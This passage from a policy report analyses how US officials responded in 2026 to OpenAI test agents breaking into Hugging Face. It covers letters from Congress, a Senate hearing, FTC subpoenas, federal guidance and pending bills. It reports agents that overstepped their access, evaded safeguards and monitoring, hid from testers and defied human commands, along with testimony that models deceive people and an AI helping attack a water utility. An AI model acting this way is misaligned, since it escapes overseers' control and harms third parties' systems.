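| Date | Writers | Cybersecurity | Corporate negligence | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 31 | Ogles and Ramirez | "security guardrails intended to prevent the misuse of AI models" | "failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time" | "models overcame controls" |
| August 10 | Casar and 28 colleagues | "deeply troubling cybersecurity incident" | "potential negligence on the part of OpenAI" | "in defiance of human commands" |
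| September 9 | Blumenthal | "could be considered a federal crime" | "prioritize the performance and profit" | "evade its safeguards and monitoring" |
| September 9 | Hawley | "this AI hacking incident" | "reckless" | "subversion of human oversight" |

Every letter contains all three concerns, so officials cannot be sorted into camps by concern. The writers differed in what they wanted to find out. Ogles and Ramirez asked how companies could secure their test environments and how reliable guardrails against misuse were, although nobody had misused anything. They treated the agents as having escaped from a poorly secured environment.

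Casar's group of 29 representatives also called the attack a threat to national security. Their letter opens with a cybersecurity incident, but they also used it to ask about misalignment, including why the agent had acquired its objective and whether any model had tried to undermine OpenAI's ability to "control, align, or oversee" later models.

Blumenthal discussed the technical problem in the most detail. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and disclosed that it was "less monitorable" than earlier models. Blumenthal asked why the company had deployed it weeks after its agents were caught evading safeguards. He also complained that OpenAI had limited the outside investigation to one week of activity, a limit Fortune (2026) had also reported. The limit matters because the agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May.

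Hawley's letter addressed both the break-in and warnings about extinction. He wrote that he would examine the attack "along with growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. He cited Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hawley then asked what would happen if agents broke into banks or utilities, and who would be liable.

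Hawley also claimed more than the evidence showed when he wrote that OpenAI knew its agents were behaving this way and let the evaluations continue. The outside investigators had not determined when the company found out. OpenAI admitted that it had missed warnings, which is evidence of carelessness but doesn't prove that anyone knowingly let an attack go on.

In 2023 Hawley had told witnesses that his nightmare was a few corporations controlling AI. His view of the companies hadn't changed much, but he now had a documented case in which a company did not control its own systems, so he could discuss loss of control without dropping his earlier concern.

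### Who pays, and who intended it

On September 30, Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Altman declined to attend. The witnesses included the heads of METR and Apollo Research, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI development. The hearing was about control of AI systems, which had been a minor topic for the senators who questioned Bengio and Russell in July 2023.

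Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo told the senators that models were already knowingly deceiving people while pursuing other goals. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how long it would be before AI systems reasoned in a form people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. He said that a year earlier researchers had seen one OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, and that nobody had a reliable way to monitor this.

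Hawley said, "If you break it, you pay for it." Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, explained that this is difficult because criminal laws traditionally require prosecutors to prove that a person intended the act. A human hacker can be charged, but when AI agents break in while trying to pass a test, there may be no person who intended the break-in. Ohm suggested that when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure, companies should be strictly liable, meaning they pay whether or not they were careless.

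At the same hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial-security company Dragos described an ordinary case of misuse, an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system had pointed a human attacker toward the network that runs the plant and had tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. That defense works equally well whether a person or an AI agent is guessing, but prosecuting the attacker or suspending his account works only when a person is behind the attack, as in Monterrey.

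A private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's computer hacking law. It asked a court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, took the negligence approach further than anyone else. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Lau and colleagues' October roundup. The agency is well placed to investigate whether a company kept its promises to customers, and it can do so without deciding whether an AI system was out of control. It can also compel answers, which the letters from Congress could not.

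### Had the security framing prepared officials?

Officials may have responded quickly because years of talk about hackers and foreign rivals had given them the habits and offices to deal with agents. Ogles and Ramirez's subcommittee held a hearing on AI security on June 4, eight weeks before the two wrote to Altman. Pillsbury's *Unpacking the House Homeland Security Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hearing* describes the hearing's theme as AI's help to both attackers and defenders. In the Tech Policy Press transcript, an opening statement calls agents "an entirely new attack surface our defenses were never built to withstand".

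On October 16 the Commerce Department's AI center, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the most practical guidance, ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of agents. They urged developers to limit agents' access to tools and networks and to put monitoring systems out of the agents' reach. Both measures guard against the agent itself. The remit announced for the Commerce center in 2025 had left out loss of control, so the guidance is good evidence that people hired to deal with misuse can adapt to misaligned systems.

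Other observations count against that explanation. The June hearing was about adversaries. The "attack surface" remark was about enemies getting in through agents, and the House Homeland Security Committee's summary, *ICYMI* (2026), emphasized the need for American leadership. The framing seems to have misled the subcommittee at first, since it responded to a misalignment incident by asking about guardrails against misuse. Security talk had not kept the agencies strong either, as CISA had lost more than 1,000 staff since early 2025, according to a June statement from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026).

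The other explanation is that a visible incident got officials to respond when neither kind of warning had. Blumenthal quoted an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Officials responded when one of these incidents reached someone else's computers. One of the three outside investigators called that incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and Hobbhahn used nearly the same words in the Senate. AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) described growing concern in Washington that AI might "elude human control".

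The timing complicates this. OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, but according to Lau and colleagues' September roundup, public attention shifted from cybersecurity to loss of control in September. In between, the investigators showed that the agents had worked to hide from their own testers, other companies disclosed cases, and Coxon resigned. On its own, the attack had looked like a hack, and people with access to the transcripts had to explain why it was also a loss of control.

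Coxon's resignation may have played a large part. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a Semafor report that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were negotiating a safety bill "motivated largely" by it. Semafor's sources were unnamed people close to the talks. If they are right, a warning about extinction that didn't mention terrorists moved two senior Republicans. But the heads of the leading companies had signed a warning about extinction in 2023 without that effect. Most plausibly, the incidents made an old warning believable, though the same months also brought an election campaign in which voters were angry about data centers.

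The incidents seem to explain why officials responded, while the security framing affected who responded and what they could do. Congress also had bills ready, which fits Kingdon's account of policy solutions that exist before the problem they are applied to. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill dated from 2025, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had introduced the FRONTIER Act in June, a month before the attack.

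### Congress by December

Many of the proposals now written in Congress combine hacking with loss of control. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists them under separate headings, but the contents overlap:

- The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report incidents and submit to independent audits. It would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or internal use of a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk", so it would reach models that a company never releases.
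- Bernie Sanders and Casar's bill would ban superintelligence. Its definition includes the capacity to enter secured systems without authorization and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down.
- Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the homeland security secretary order it.
- Maria Cantwell's framework would make developers report "the loss of control over autonomous agents" alongside dangerous hacking abilities.
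- Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would let victims of hacking by agents sue.

Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act takes the same approach as California's legislators did in 2024. According to Legal 500's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026), it would make developers liable for harm caused by an AI system's conduct if that conduct would be unlawful for a person. This avoids Ohm's problem with intent.

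Anthropic circulated a weaker draft in October. As Lau and colleagues describe it, the Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable, imminent and roughly on the scale that California's SB 53 treats as catastrophic. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, but a company could have a repeat of the Hugging Face attack without coming near the threshold. After safety advocates criticized the draft, Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds.

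None of this had produced a federal law by early December. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills in September. That month Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" and then signed his voluntary accord with the companies. In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, whose vice chairs include a Defense Department official and the head of the FTC. Choosing an intelligence chief to lead the government's review is a clear example of the security framing. The force has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to assess the risks and opportunities of AI.

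In the midterm elections, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January. Leaders of House committees had already asked five companies to report misalignment and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection. The request is not binding, but it would cover a case like OpenAI's internal coding agents, where nobody outside the company was harmed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House members from both parties also formed a caucus to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction, drawing on contacts in industry and the intelligence community.

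Trump can still veto bills, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. On December 4, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas might become law, even though Sanders was calling AI development a national emergency.

Congress came closer to agreement on China. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, both supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill.
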